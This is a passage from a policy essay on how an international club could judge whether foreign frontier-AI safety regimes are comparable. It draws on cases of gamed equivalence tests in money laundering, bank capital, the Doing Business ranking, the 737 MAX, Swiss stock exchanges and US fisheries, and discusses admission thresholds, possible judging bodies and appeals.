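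The exception should give a developer less than recognition of its country would, to keep pressure on governments. The American treatment of Category 2 airlines is a possible model. A developer with an individual certificate could keep selling its existing services in the club but couldn't add new ones or buy more advanced chips until its country had a law. The club could also limit how many times it renews the certificate. A limit would be hard on a developer whose government never acts, but without one the exception could easily become permanent.

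The EU seems to use its exceptions sparingly. Of the 12 African countries under a general ban, only Angola has exceptions. According to EUbusiness, if an airline is listed because of poor state oversight, the state normally has to fix that oversight before the airline can come off the list. An AI club might need exceptions more often at first, since few countries have frontier safety laws.

Certifying individual developers also requires some cooperation from their home government. A government could forbid foreign inspections, or secretly order a company to hand over a model's weights, and no auditor could prevent that. The club should require a written promise from the government not to obstruct inspectors or punish employees who talk to them. If the government refuses, its developers would have to stay out, however careful they are.

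A small country that is willing but has few experts could get help instead. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation they propose could monitor companies for states that want this. A country with a single frontier developer could pass a short law requiring safety testing and giving the club's inspectors a right to enter. The same people might carry out the same inspections as under an individual certificate, but the developer could no longer refuse them entry.

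## How equivalence tests have been gamed in other fields

No AI equivalence test has run long enough for anyone to game it. But governments and companies have had years to learn how to pass similar tests of money-laundering controls, bank capital, business regulation and aircraft design, and in each field they benefited from appearing to meet a common standard. Some of what they did to appear to meet it was manipulation, but much of it required no bad faith.

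### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gives each country two sets of grades. Technical compliance grades measure how well the country's laws meet 40 recommendations. Effectiveness grades measure how well the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as investigating and prosecuting money laundering.

FATF publicly lists countries with serious failings, and foreign banks become warier of doing business there. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on FATF's "grey list" cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

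Governments have improved their anti-money-laundering laws much more than their results. FATF (2022) reports that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But only 10 per cent supervised banks and other businesses effectively, and 97 per cent got a low or moderate grade for preventing laundering in the private sector. Similarly, 52 per cent had adequate laws on identifying a company's real owners, which should stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies, but only 9 per cent applied them effectively. FATF says many countries take a "tick box" approach.

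The true gap may be somewhat smaller. FATF updated the legal grades after follow-up reviews where it could, but took the effectiveness grades from the original evaluations, some of them years old. A country that had since improved both its laws and its policing would get credit only for the laws. This also gave governments a reason to start with legislation.

Independent studies find that listing changes laws, but offer less evidence on whether it reduces crime. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries brought their terrorist-financing laws into line with FATF's standard more quickly. To test actual conduct for *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more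 often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, so an assessor who relied on countries' reputations would have got the comparison backwards.

FATF has since redesigned its evaluations. It planned to return to each country sooner, focus on the country's biggest risks and follow up with specific actions.

### Bank capital

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, sets the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so a loan to a safe government counts for less than a loan to a risky company.

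The Basel Committee grades its members' rules against its standards. According to its *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments*, consistent rules help maintain public confidence and give international banks a level playing field. In 2014 the Committee found American rules "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant".

Banks under identical rules can report different capital ratios because many large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital, which saves it money. The Basel Committee asked 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same borrowers. The July volume of its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) converts their answers into capital ratios. Against a benchmark of 10 per cent, 22 banks would have been within one percentage point, but some outliers would have been as much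 as two points above or below it. A bank with €10 billion of capital could therefore have reported a ratio of 12 per cent or 8 per cent, depending on whether it valued the same risk-weighted assets at €83 billion or €125 billion.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky each one was. Their estimates varied most for governments and least for companies. The Committee suggests that a shortage of data on defaults may explain some of the differences. AI developers have even less data on catastrophes, so two evaluators might agree on which model is more dangerous but disagree on whether either is safe enough to release.

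The Basel Committee's December volume covers a similar exercise in which 17 banks assessed identical trading portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was 24 to 30 per cent of the average. Most of this variation came from the freedom the rules gave banks in designing their models. When the Committee applied the same three assumptions to every bank's calculation of one common risk measure, the variation fell by only about a third.

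These exercises don't show that banks chose their methods to hold less capital. The Committee didn't try to judge which models were right, and it considers some variety useful because identical models could make the financial system less stable. But a bank that can choose its method and profits from a lower capital requirement has the ability and the incentive to game the rules.

The Committee responded by narrowing banks' choices and proposing that they disclose more. Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026) found in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* that comparisons are still difficult. Risk-weighted assets average about 30 per cent of total assets at the largest British, Swiss, Canadian, Japanese and EU banks, but 45 per cent at American banks and 55 per cent at Chinese ones. Part of the difference comes from how countries measure risk.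 For lending alone, the American figure would be 24 per cent under the banks' own models, broadly in line with most of the others, but American rules largely prevent banks from relying on those models.

Baudino and colleagues also found that countries with higher risk weights often require lower capital ratios. Anyone who compared only the required ratios would give those countries too little credit. It is too early to say how well the reforms have worked. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Thematic assessments*, countries must fully implement the reforms before the Committee can test banks' consistency again.

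### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start a company, borrow money or pay taxes. Verdict (2021) reports that leaders including David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin used the ranking to set national targets, and that the Bank made some of its loans conditional on a better rank. In 2012 Putin ordered his officials to lift Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Russia ranked 28th in the last edition.

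Some Russian rules surely became simpler, but governments could also aim their reforms at what the ranking measured. It covered only one or two cities per country. In China these were Beijing and Shanghai, so faster permits in any other city did not improve the country's rank.

The ranking also relied mainly on experts' accounts of what the law required. In 2015, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared these accounts with the World Bank's surveys of companies in developing countries. They found that the official time for a procedure poorly predicted how long companies said it took. Where rules were strict but enforcement was weak, companies made deals with officials instead of following the rules.

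The World Bank's own staff then altered some scores. Lawyers hired by the Bank reconstructed what happened to China's score in October 2017 (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*). At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained for months about their country's ranking.

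On 16 October a member of the ranking team's leadership approved the final report, which put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Over the next three days, staff looked for ways to raise China's rank. Adding Hong Kong's data would have put China 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai would have helped rival countries too. A few team leaders then changed three data points, which added nearly one point to China's score and returned China to 78th.

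They looked for answers that could reasonably be questioned. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and because the law was unique to China, the change wouldn't alter any other country's score.

In 2019 a World Bank manager wanted Jordan removed from first place on the Doing Business list of top reformers. A staff member went to Jordan and found its data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The Bank also sold the Saudi government advice under an extensive set of contracts. Machen and colleagues don't accuse any government of misconduct. Georgieva rejected the findings about her own role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*.

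The World Bank ended the ranking in 2021. Its successor, *Business Ready*, surveys companies as well as experts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Countries that buy foreign aircraft usually rely partly on the exporting country's safety approval. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that a 2008 agreement lets the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) streamline their checks of each other's work. EASA became less and less involved in American projects after the agreement took effect in 2011, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The FAA seemed to deserve this trust, since American airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years.

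The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing had designed the software for high-speed turns and later modified it to act more aggressively at low speeds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities then reviewed the approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had followed its process for modified aircraft, which required a new assessment only of the changed parts and anything they affected. The process handled individual changes well but not their combined effect. Some of the design rules dated from 1967. The reviewers warned that an aircraft could comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

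According to the review, the FAA lacked the resources and expertise to examine the relevant changes fully (Insurance Journal, 2019). The FAA had authorized some Boeing employees to approve design changes, and the reviewers found evidence that the company had put "undue pressures" on them.

Foreign regulators said they would not rely on the FAA's decision to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, FlightGlobal reported. EASA worked on the problem with the FAA, Boeing and other regulators for 20 months, and ultimately proposed the same changes as the FAA. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* also commits the agency to keep monitoring the MAX in service. Patrick Ky, then EASA's head, said that EASA would make its own assessments of American aircraft in future, according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*.

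This independence can burden manufacturers. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* quotes a complaint that regulators' different readings of the same rule had forced late design changes without making aircraft safer. GAO found that EASA's engineers check the technical basis for a manufacturer's claims of compliance, while the FAA usually doesn't, but GAO could not tell whether EASA's checks lead to safer aircraft.

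### What an AI regime could do on paper

A government that wanted access to an AI club could use most of these methods without breaking the club's rules.

| Mechanism | What an AI regime could do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Laws copied without capacity | Adopt the EU's duties word for word and give the regulator five staff | Grade law and practice separately, and let the lower grade decide |
| Freedom in measurement | Let developers choose the test settings and the pass mark | Send every regulator the same case and compare their answers |
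| Effort moved to what is scored | Inspect only the models and dangers on the club's questionnaire | Vary the questions and make unannounced checks |
| Pressure on the scorer | Offer the club's assessors funding or consulting contracts | Fund assessors independently and publish a reason for every late change |
| Reliance that outlasts its grounds | Win recognition, then let developers approve their own models | Set an expiry date and recheck some of the approvals |

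Grading law and practice separately would expose a country that had copied a law without enforcing it, but wouldn't make the country enforce it. FATF has graded effectiveness since 2013, and the gap between law and practice was still wide in 2022. If the lower of the two grades decided admission, governments would have a much stronger reason to improve their practice. But the club might be tiny, since only 9 per cent of countries would have passed on company ownership.

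To compare regulators directly, the club could describe a fictional developer whose model has borderline test results and ask each regulator whether it would allow the release. The Basel exercises, which used made-up portfolios, quickly revealed differences that comparing the rules could not. But a regulator that knows it is being tested can answer strictly and remain lenient at home. The Basel Committee similarly warns that its exercises show how much banks' results could vary, not how much they actually vary.

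Unannounced checks partly avoid that problem. *Global Shell Games* observed ordinary behaviour because the firms didn't know they were being tested. An AI club could have an employee of a cooperative developer send the regulator a realistic safety complaint, then see whether anyone followed it up. Governments can fairly ask to know the standard in advance, but they don't need to know which cases the club will check.

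The World Bank's own staff altered China's score, so unannounced checks would not have protected it. Publishing the data wasn't enough either, because each altered answer looked defensible. If the Bank had needed to publish a reason for every change after the report's approval on 16 October, it would have had to explain why three late changes all helped China. That rule wouldn't stop someone from influencing the scores earlier, so assessors also need budgets and careers that don't depend on the governments they grade.

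An expiry date alone would probably not have caught the problem with the MAX. A review of the FAA in 2016 would have found an excellent safety record and renewed its recognition. Rechecking individual approvals is more promising. Suppose a foreign regulator approves 12 AI models a year and one approval is unsound. If the club thoroughly rechecks three at random, it has a 25 per cent chance of finding that one. It could improve its chances by choosing models with new features, especially models the developer calls minor updates. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, countries would depend on one another's regulators much as EASA depended on the FAA.

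### Whether copied laws can build real capacity

There is a good case for being patient with governments that copy laws. Prosecutors can't charge anyone without a statute, and a regulator usually needs a legal mandate before it can hire inspectors. FATF says that when countries respond poorly to their risks, it is often because they haven't yet had time to put policies into practice. Most countries now have financial intelligence units and specialists in recovering criminal assets. Money laundering prosecutions are still rare in most of these countries, but the countries have at least gained staff who can learn the work.

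The trading-portfolio exercises offer some support for this view. Banks' results from a fairly new type of model, which estimates losses from defaults and credit downgrades, varied less in the second exercise than in the first. The Basel Committee thinks this may reflect more mature practice. But the first exercise included some models that regulators hadn't approved, so their absence from the second may explain part of the narrower spread.

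Copying another country's law can remove the pressure to improve. Pritchett and other development researchers use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for the way organisations gain legitimacy by looking like successful ones without doing the same work. A government that gets into a club with a copied law has less reason to pay for inspectors.

FATF's 2022 figures don't show which effect is stronger. To find out, researchers would need to grade the same country's effectiveness at least twice after it passed a law. More than 80 per cent of FATF members understood and responded to their risks well, compared with 19 per cent of other countries. Experience could explain the gap, but so could money, because FATF's members tend to have large economies.

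An AI club could therefore accept a copied law as grounds for provisional recognition, but not for renewal. Suppose the new regulator starts with five staff. If it has 30 after two years and has sent back a developer's test report for inadequate testing, the law is probably building capacity. If it still has five and has approved everything, the club has little reason to renew. The club also can't wait as long as FATF has, because AI developers may release several generations of models before a regulator learns to examine the first.

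## Who should decide

At the end of a two-year trial, someone has to judge whether a regulator's extra staff and one rejected test report are enough to keep its country in the club. Each importing state could decide for itself, the club could create a body to decide for all its members, or experts from other governments could review the regime.

### Three possible judges

The usual first argument for letting each state decide for itself is accountability. If a foreign model harms people in Canada, Canadians can vote out the government that let it in, but they can't vote out an international secretariat. A government can also act within days, and its own courts can review what it does. But a government that judges its own companies' rivals has a conflict of interest, and few governments employ enough people who can test a frontier model. Developers will also hesitate to show secrets to a rival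 power. Separate decisions multiply the work too, since ten members that each assess 20 outsiders must carry out 200 assessments, while a common body would need 20.

With a common body, members would also open and close their markets together, so a rejected developer couldn't enter through the most lenient member. Trager and colleagues would give seats on its board to frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society. Since domestic regulators would still deal with developers, most trade secrets would stay in their home country, but the body would see mainly what the regulator chose to show it. Members with a lot of trade at stake could also delay a vote to withdraw recognition.

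In a peer review, officials from several governments examine another government's regime and report on it, as they do for FATF and the Basel Committee. Its defenders argue that someone who inspects companies for a living can tell a working inspection programme from one that exists only on paper. Governments may also take criticism better from colleagues who will face the same review. In the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, experts from two countries lead each review, and the country under review can't block the report. But reviewers know they will be reviewed in turn, which encourages leniency. Most review groups also have no market they could close to a country that does badly.

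| | Importing state | Club body | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong in a few countries | Pooled from all members | Practical, but reviewers have jobs at home |
| Access to secrets | Poor between rivals | Mostly through the foreign regulator | Fair between governments that trust each other |
| Independence | Weak if its own companies compete | Better, though members fund and staff it | Mixed, because reviewers will need leniency too |
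| Speed | Days, if the government wants to act | Probably months | Often a year or more |
| Power to withdraw recognition | Full, but only for its own market | Full, if members obey | Usually none |

An importing state looks best on speed and power, but two cases show how differently states can use that power.

### The EU and the Swiss stock exchanges

Since January 2018, EU rules have restricted where investment firms may trade shares. At first, if a share traded in the EU, firms generally had to buy and sell it on an EU trading venue or on a foreign exchange that the European Commission had recognised as equivalent. The largest Swiss companies' shares traded in both the EU and Switzerland, so if the Commission had not recognised the Swiss exchange, EU firms would have had to stop trading them in Zurich.

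In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017), the Commission found that Switzerland met all four conditions for recognition: it authorised and supervised its exchanges, had clear rules for admitting shares, made companies keep investors informed, and prevented insider dealing and market manipulation. The Commission nevertheless limited recognition to one year, and wrote that any extension should take particular account of progress towards a separate agreement on how Switzerland takes part in the EU's single market.

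Mondaq notes that American, Hong Kong and Australian exchanges got recognition with no time limit, and that no legal or supervisory weakness explained the limit on Switzerland's. The Commission gave two reasons for the limit in a press release that Mondo Visione republished. Swiss trading had a bigger effect on the integrity of EU markets because every share in Switzerland's top-20 index also traded in the EU, and the two sides' close commercial ties required a special framework. The first reason would justify watching Swiss supervisors closely, but it doesn't explain why recognition should depend on a treaty about other subjects.

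The Commission extended recognition once, for six months. The Swiss government then asked for clarifications of the draft treaty on state subsidies, wage protection and free movement, and its parliament wanted further negotiations. The Commission let recognition lapse on 30 June 2019. Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* (2019) describes how Switzerland got round the loss by banning EU exchanges from trading the shares of companies listed in Switzerland. Because those shares no longer traded in the EU, the EU's restriction no longer applied to them, and European investors could keep buying them in Zurich.

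Bruegel found no visible harm to Swiss share prices or trading volumes in the first few weeks. Loyens & Loeff's *Look back* lists blocked dual listings and friction in cross-border mergers as later costs. But the EU didn't get its treaty, because Switzerland broke off the talks in 2021. In 2024 the EU narrowed its trading rule to exclude Swiss shares. Switzerland then lifted its ban from 1 May 2025, and according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025), it still wanted recognition.

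The EU had much less leverage than its size suggested, because Switzerland could make the restriction irrelevant with a rule of its own. A country that supplies chips or models that the club's members depend on might get around a restriction in a similar way. The Commission published its reasons, which show that Switzerland met the conditions but that renewal would depend on a political one. Publication exposed this political condition but did not stop the Commission from imposing it. The decision also had no procedure for contesting the outcome. Because recognition expired, the Commission never had to make a finding against Swiss supervision that Switzerland could have disputed.

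An expiry date is meant to make renewal depend on fresh evidence about the regulator, but here it gave the Commission a bargaining tool every few months. A club that uses expiry dates should therefore state in advance the grounds for refusing renewal.

### American decisions on foreign fisheries

The US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 bans imports of fish caught with methods that kill or seriously injure more marine mammals than American standards allow. To export fish to the United States, a country needs a "comparability finding" from a US agency, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The agency asks whether the country's rules, however different, are "comparable in effectiveness" to American ones. An AI club would have to ask almost exactly the same question about foreign safety rules.

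The foreign government has to supply the proof. It lists the mammals in its waters, estimates how many its fishing fleets kill each year, and describes its monitoring and laws. If too little is known about a fishery's contact with mammals, the agency puts the fishery in the higher-risk group, which faces the fuller test, so a government can't get an easier test by collecting no data.

In September 2025 the agency announced its first decisions for every country that wanted to export, after assessing about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations and territories (*Implementation of Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions*, 2025). Several nations reapplied successfully. The second column counts the current lists in NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*.

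| Result | September 2025 | After updates to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All fisheries accepted | 89 | 93 |
| Some accepted, some refused | 34 | 32 |
| All refused after an application | 8 | 6 |
| All refused because the government didn't apply | 4 | 4 |

The agency refused 240 fisheries in 2025, about one in ten. Its findings run until the end of 2029, but it can revoke them earlier. A refused country can reapply at any time. Ireland, Grenada and New Caledonia dealt with the agency's objections and regained full access in March 2026, less than three months after the import bans began. For these exporters, the threat of exclusion worked quickly, probably because the agency had published a report on each applicant, so they knew what to fix.

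It is harder to say whether the agency was willing to exclude any important exporters. Southern Shrimp Alliance's *Marine Mammal Protection Act NOAA Fisheries Lets Foreign Fishermen Off Easy* points out that the eight applicants refused outright accounted for only about 0.05 per cent of the total value. But the alliance represents American shrimpers, who gain from stricter bans, and large exporters may have better programmes. The agency also refused some fisheries in China, Vietnam and other big exporting countries, which it could do because it judged each fishery separately.

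American courts have played a large part in this. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick* (2026) recounts that the agency didn't write detailed import rules until 2016. It then gave exporters five years to adapt and later added four more. The government fully applied the 1972 law only after environmental groups sued and reached a settlement. An importing state can leave its power unused for half a century, perhaps because a ban also hurts its own importers and restaurants.

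The courts also made the agency explain its findings. A New Zealand group sued over the Māui dolphin, one of the world's rarest, after the agency accepted two New Zealand fisheries in January 2024. In *Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2025), the court threw out the finding and called the agency's explanation "a cursory seven-page document". American law aims to bring accidental deaths of marine mammals close to zero. New Zealand's government answered "no" on the application form when asked whether it had an overarching rule with the same goal. The agency found the regimes comparable without discussing that answer.

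An AI club badly needs to let outsiders appeal a decision to admit a regime, because a wrongly admitted regime won't challenge its own admission. American law allowed such an appeal in the New Zealand case. New Zealand's government joined the case to defend its rules, so the court heard from the regime it was indirectly judging.

Appeals can take far too long for AI, though. Campaigners first petitioned the agency about the dolphins in 2019. A court banned some of the imports in 2022, and the ban ended in 2024 after the new finding. A week after the court threw out that finding, the agency accepted all of New Zealand's fisheries again. It issued further findings in March 2026. In July the court refused to block them for now but let the case continue. After seven years, the court still hasn't settled whether New Zealand's rules are comparable.

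Importers can appeal as well. In October 2025 American seafood companies challenged the refusal of swimming crab fisheries in Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. The government settled, delayed the ban and reviewed new information. In May 2026 it accepted the fisheries in Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam but again refused those in the Philippines. The reversals could mean that the first decisions were careless or that pressure worked. The settlement doesn't show which, because no court ruled on the refusals.

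### How sure the judge should be

American law requires "reasonable proof" about foreign fisheries but doesn't define the term. An AI club could set a more precise standard of proof by comparing the harm of wrongly admitting a country with the harm of wrongly excluding one.

Let *p* be the probability that a foreign regime really is comparable. If the club admits a comparable regime, members gain *B* from trade and cooperation. If it admits one that isn't comparable, they lose *H*. If it keeps the regime out, they gain and lose nothing. On average, admission is worth

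*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

Admitting a regime has a positive expected value when *p*, the probability that the regime is comparable, is greater than *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm from a wrong admission and *B* is the benefit from a right one. If the harm is nine times the benefit (*H* = 9, *B* = 1), the club should admit the regime only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the regime is comparable. For a member that gains three times as much from trade (*B* = 3), the threshold is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent.

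Suppose two club members read the same evidence and agree that a regime is 80 per cent likely to be comparable. Both would lose 9 from admitting a regime that isn't comparable, but the first would gain 1 from admitting one that is, and the second would gain 3. Admission is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 to the first and 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 to the second. They will vote in opposite ways even though neither has misread the evidence, and more expert discussion won't bring them to agree unless it changes the 80 per cent estimate.

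The formula also gives a reason not to let each importing state decide alone. If the harm of 9 fell equally on nine members but only one of them gained the 1 from trade, that member would bear a harm of 1, so its own bar would be just 50 per cent. At 80 per cent it would admit the regime and expect to gain 0.6, while the other eight together would expect to lose 1.6. A common body that counted everyone's losses would keep the bar at 90 per cent.

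A state can also set the bar too high. If keeping a rival out is worth 1 to the developers in the member with *B* = 3, and its government counts that as a benefit, the bar rises from 75 to 83 per cent. A government that was 80 per cent sure the regime was comparable would then vote no, and it could honestly say it wasn't sure enough.

*H* should include only the extra harm that admission causes. If an AI catastrophe would do 999 times as much harm as trade does good, counting all of that harm would set the bar at 99.9 per cent, which no regime could reach, including those of the club's own members. But a developer that can't sell to the club may still build the same model and serve other customers, and a virus designed with it could still cross borders. If exclusion would prevent only one-hundredth of the harm, *H* is about 10 and the bar falls to 91 per cent. Refusing chips can prevent more,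 because it can stop a developer from training the model at all. The club should therefore set a separate bar for each benefit, with a higher one for chips than for online services that it can cut off.

Experts could give *p* as a range, because nobody can measure it the way a laboratory measures a failure rate, and a single figure would look more precise than it is. If the bar is 75 per cent and the range is 80 to 85, the club can decide. If the range is 65 to 85, the club should probably look for more evidence first, for example through an unannounced inspection.

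### Bodies that could do the work

Several existing or proposed international bodies might supply the experts or even make the decision. As far as their public mandates show, none currently has the authority to inspect or grade a state's frontier AI safety regime without that state's consent.

| Body | Main purpose | Members or supporters | Power over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Better shared methods for testing AI | Nine countries and the EU, without China | None |
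| Institution proposed by Finland and Norway | Standards, verification and meetings of states | 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch | None yet, because governments haven't created it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI development, rules and standards | Proposed by China, with Shanghai as its planned seat | No inspection or grading in China's 2025 proposal |
| OECD | Policy advice, shared principles and comparison | Mostly wealthy democracies, including the United States but not China | Peer reviews in other fields, but no inspection of AI regimes |

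The network has the most relevant skills, since its members' institutes test frontier models and have tested AI agents together. They could assess the quality of a foreign regulator's tests. But the network exists to improve measurement, and if it started grading governments, some members might share less with it. China would also have good reason to object to a panel drawn only from a group it doesn't belong to.

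President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a proposal on 21 September 2026 for UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Other leaders had joined by then (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. The appeal isn't binding and doesn't specify any thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

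Whether the institution would be part of the UN is still undecided. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Stubb would prefer it to be but doesn't want to lose governments that dislike the UN, while Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the subject.

Støre compared the new institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). The IAEA is a more encouraging model for inspection than for enforcement. As Trager and colleagues note, it refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may then act. The United States and China both have a veto there. If an AI institution also referred violations to the Council, the two leading AI powers could each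 protect their own regime, and their allies', from any penalty.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, emphasising policy coordination between countries and help for developing countries. This work is useful but doesn't involve judging countries' safety regimes. An organisation led by China might get access to Chinese regulators that a Western panel wouldn't. A club would have to check the organisation's founding rules and membership before giving it a role.

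The OECD has the most experience of reviewing governments. On AI, it mainly compares policies and publishes developers' voluntary, unchecked answers to a common questionnaire about how they manage risks. Its members could agree to review one another's AI regulators, as they already review one another's bribery laws. That seems the quickest way to start peer review, but China isn't a member and would have to agree to take part.

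### Separating the facts from the decision

The disagreement between the members with bars of 90 and 75 per cent suggests a division of labour. Technical experts are better placed to estimate how likely a regime is to be comparable, but how much risk to accept in return for trade is a political choice for which governments answer to voters. The club could therefore have a panel of experts make this estimate and let governments decide how to act on it.

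The panel might include staff from members' testing institutes, regulators from countries outside the club, and independent auditors. It would report on each duty separately, giving its evidence and a range of confidence. The foreign government would see a draft, correct errors, and mark what had to stay secret. To protect developers, the panel could read sensitive records at the regulator's office without taking copies.

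Governments would agree on the confidence level required for each product before they knew which country was applying. Suppose they chose 75 per cent for online services and 90 per cent for chips, and the panel was 80 to 85 per cent confident that a country's regime was comparable. The club would open its market to that country's online services but refuse chips until the next review. A government that wanted a different result would have to dispute the panel's findings or argue openly for changing the required level.

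This separation can't be complete, because the experts have to decide what counts as comparable before they can estimate how likely it is. A panel that accepts resident inspectors in place of a reporting law has made a policy judgement. The club can limit the problem by telling the panel which duties allow substitutes. Experts may also skew their estimates if they know the bar for admission. An expert who wants a country admitted could report 76 per cent when she believes 70. Using two separate teams would make this harder, although they could share the same bias.

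Governments might also ignore the panel, and the Swiss case shows that publishing reasons wouldn't stop them. The club's founding agreement should therefore list the safety grounds on which members may refuse or withdraw recognition. Exclusions on other grounds, such as a trade dispute, would need a separate rule. Politics would still influence the club, but a foreign government would at least know whether improving its AI regulation could get it in.

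Every decision should have a review date, but the club also needs a faster way to respond to danger. It could let any member suspend access on its own for 30 days, after which the suspension would end unless the other members voted to extend it. A member could abuse this power to delay a rival's product launch, so the club might take it away from a member after the others refuse to extend two of its suspensions.

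Countries that the club has refused should be able to appeal, and so should people in member states who think it has admitted a country with a lax regime. A small panel of judges with security clearance could check whether the decision dealt with the important evidence, including any secret part. The panel should have a deadline of perhaps 90 days, and it shouldn't send the same case back repeatedly, as has happened in the dispute over New Zealand's dolphins. If the club's second explanation also failed, the judges could decide the case themselves.

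The club should also say what happens during an appeal. In the crab case, environmental groups argued that American rules required the ban to apply during the reconsideration, but the dispute ended before a court decided the question. Existing arrangements for online services could usually continue, but chip deliveries should wait for the ruling.

Founding members should go through the same review before they judge anyone else. If the panel were only 60 per cent confident in a founder's regime, the club would have to lower its standard, give that founder a deadline to improve or admit that it applies a stricter test to outsiders. Any of these would be uncomfortable, but the founders would find out whether their standard was achievable before using it to close a market.
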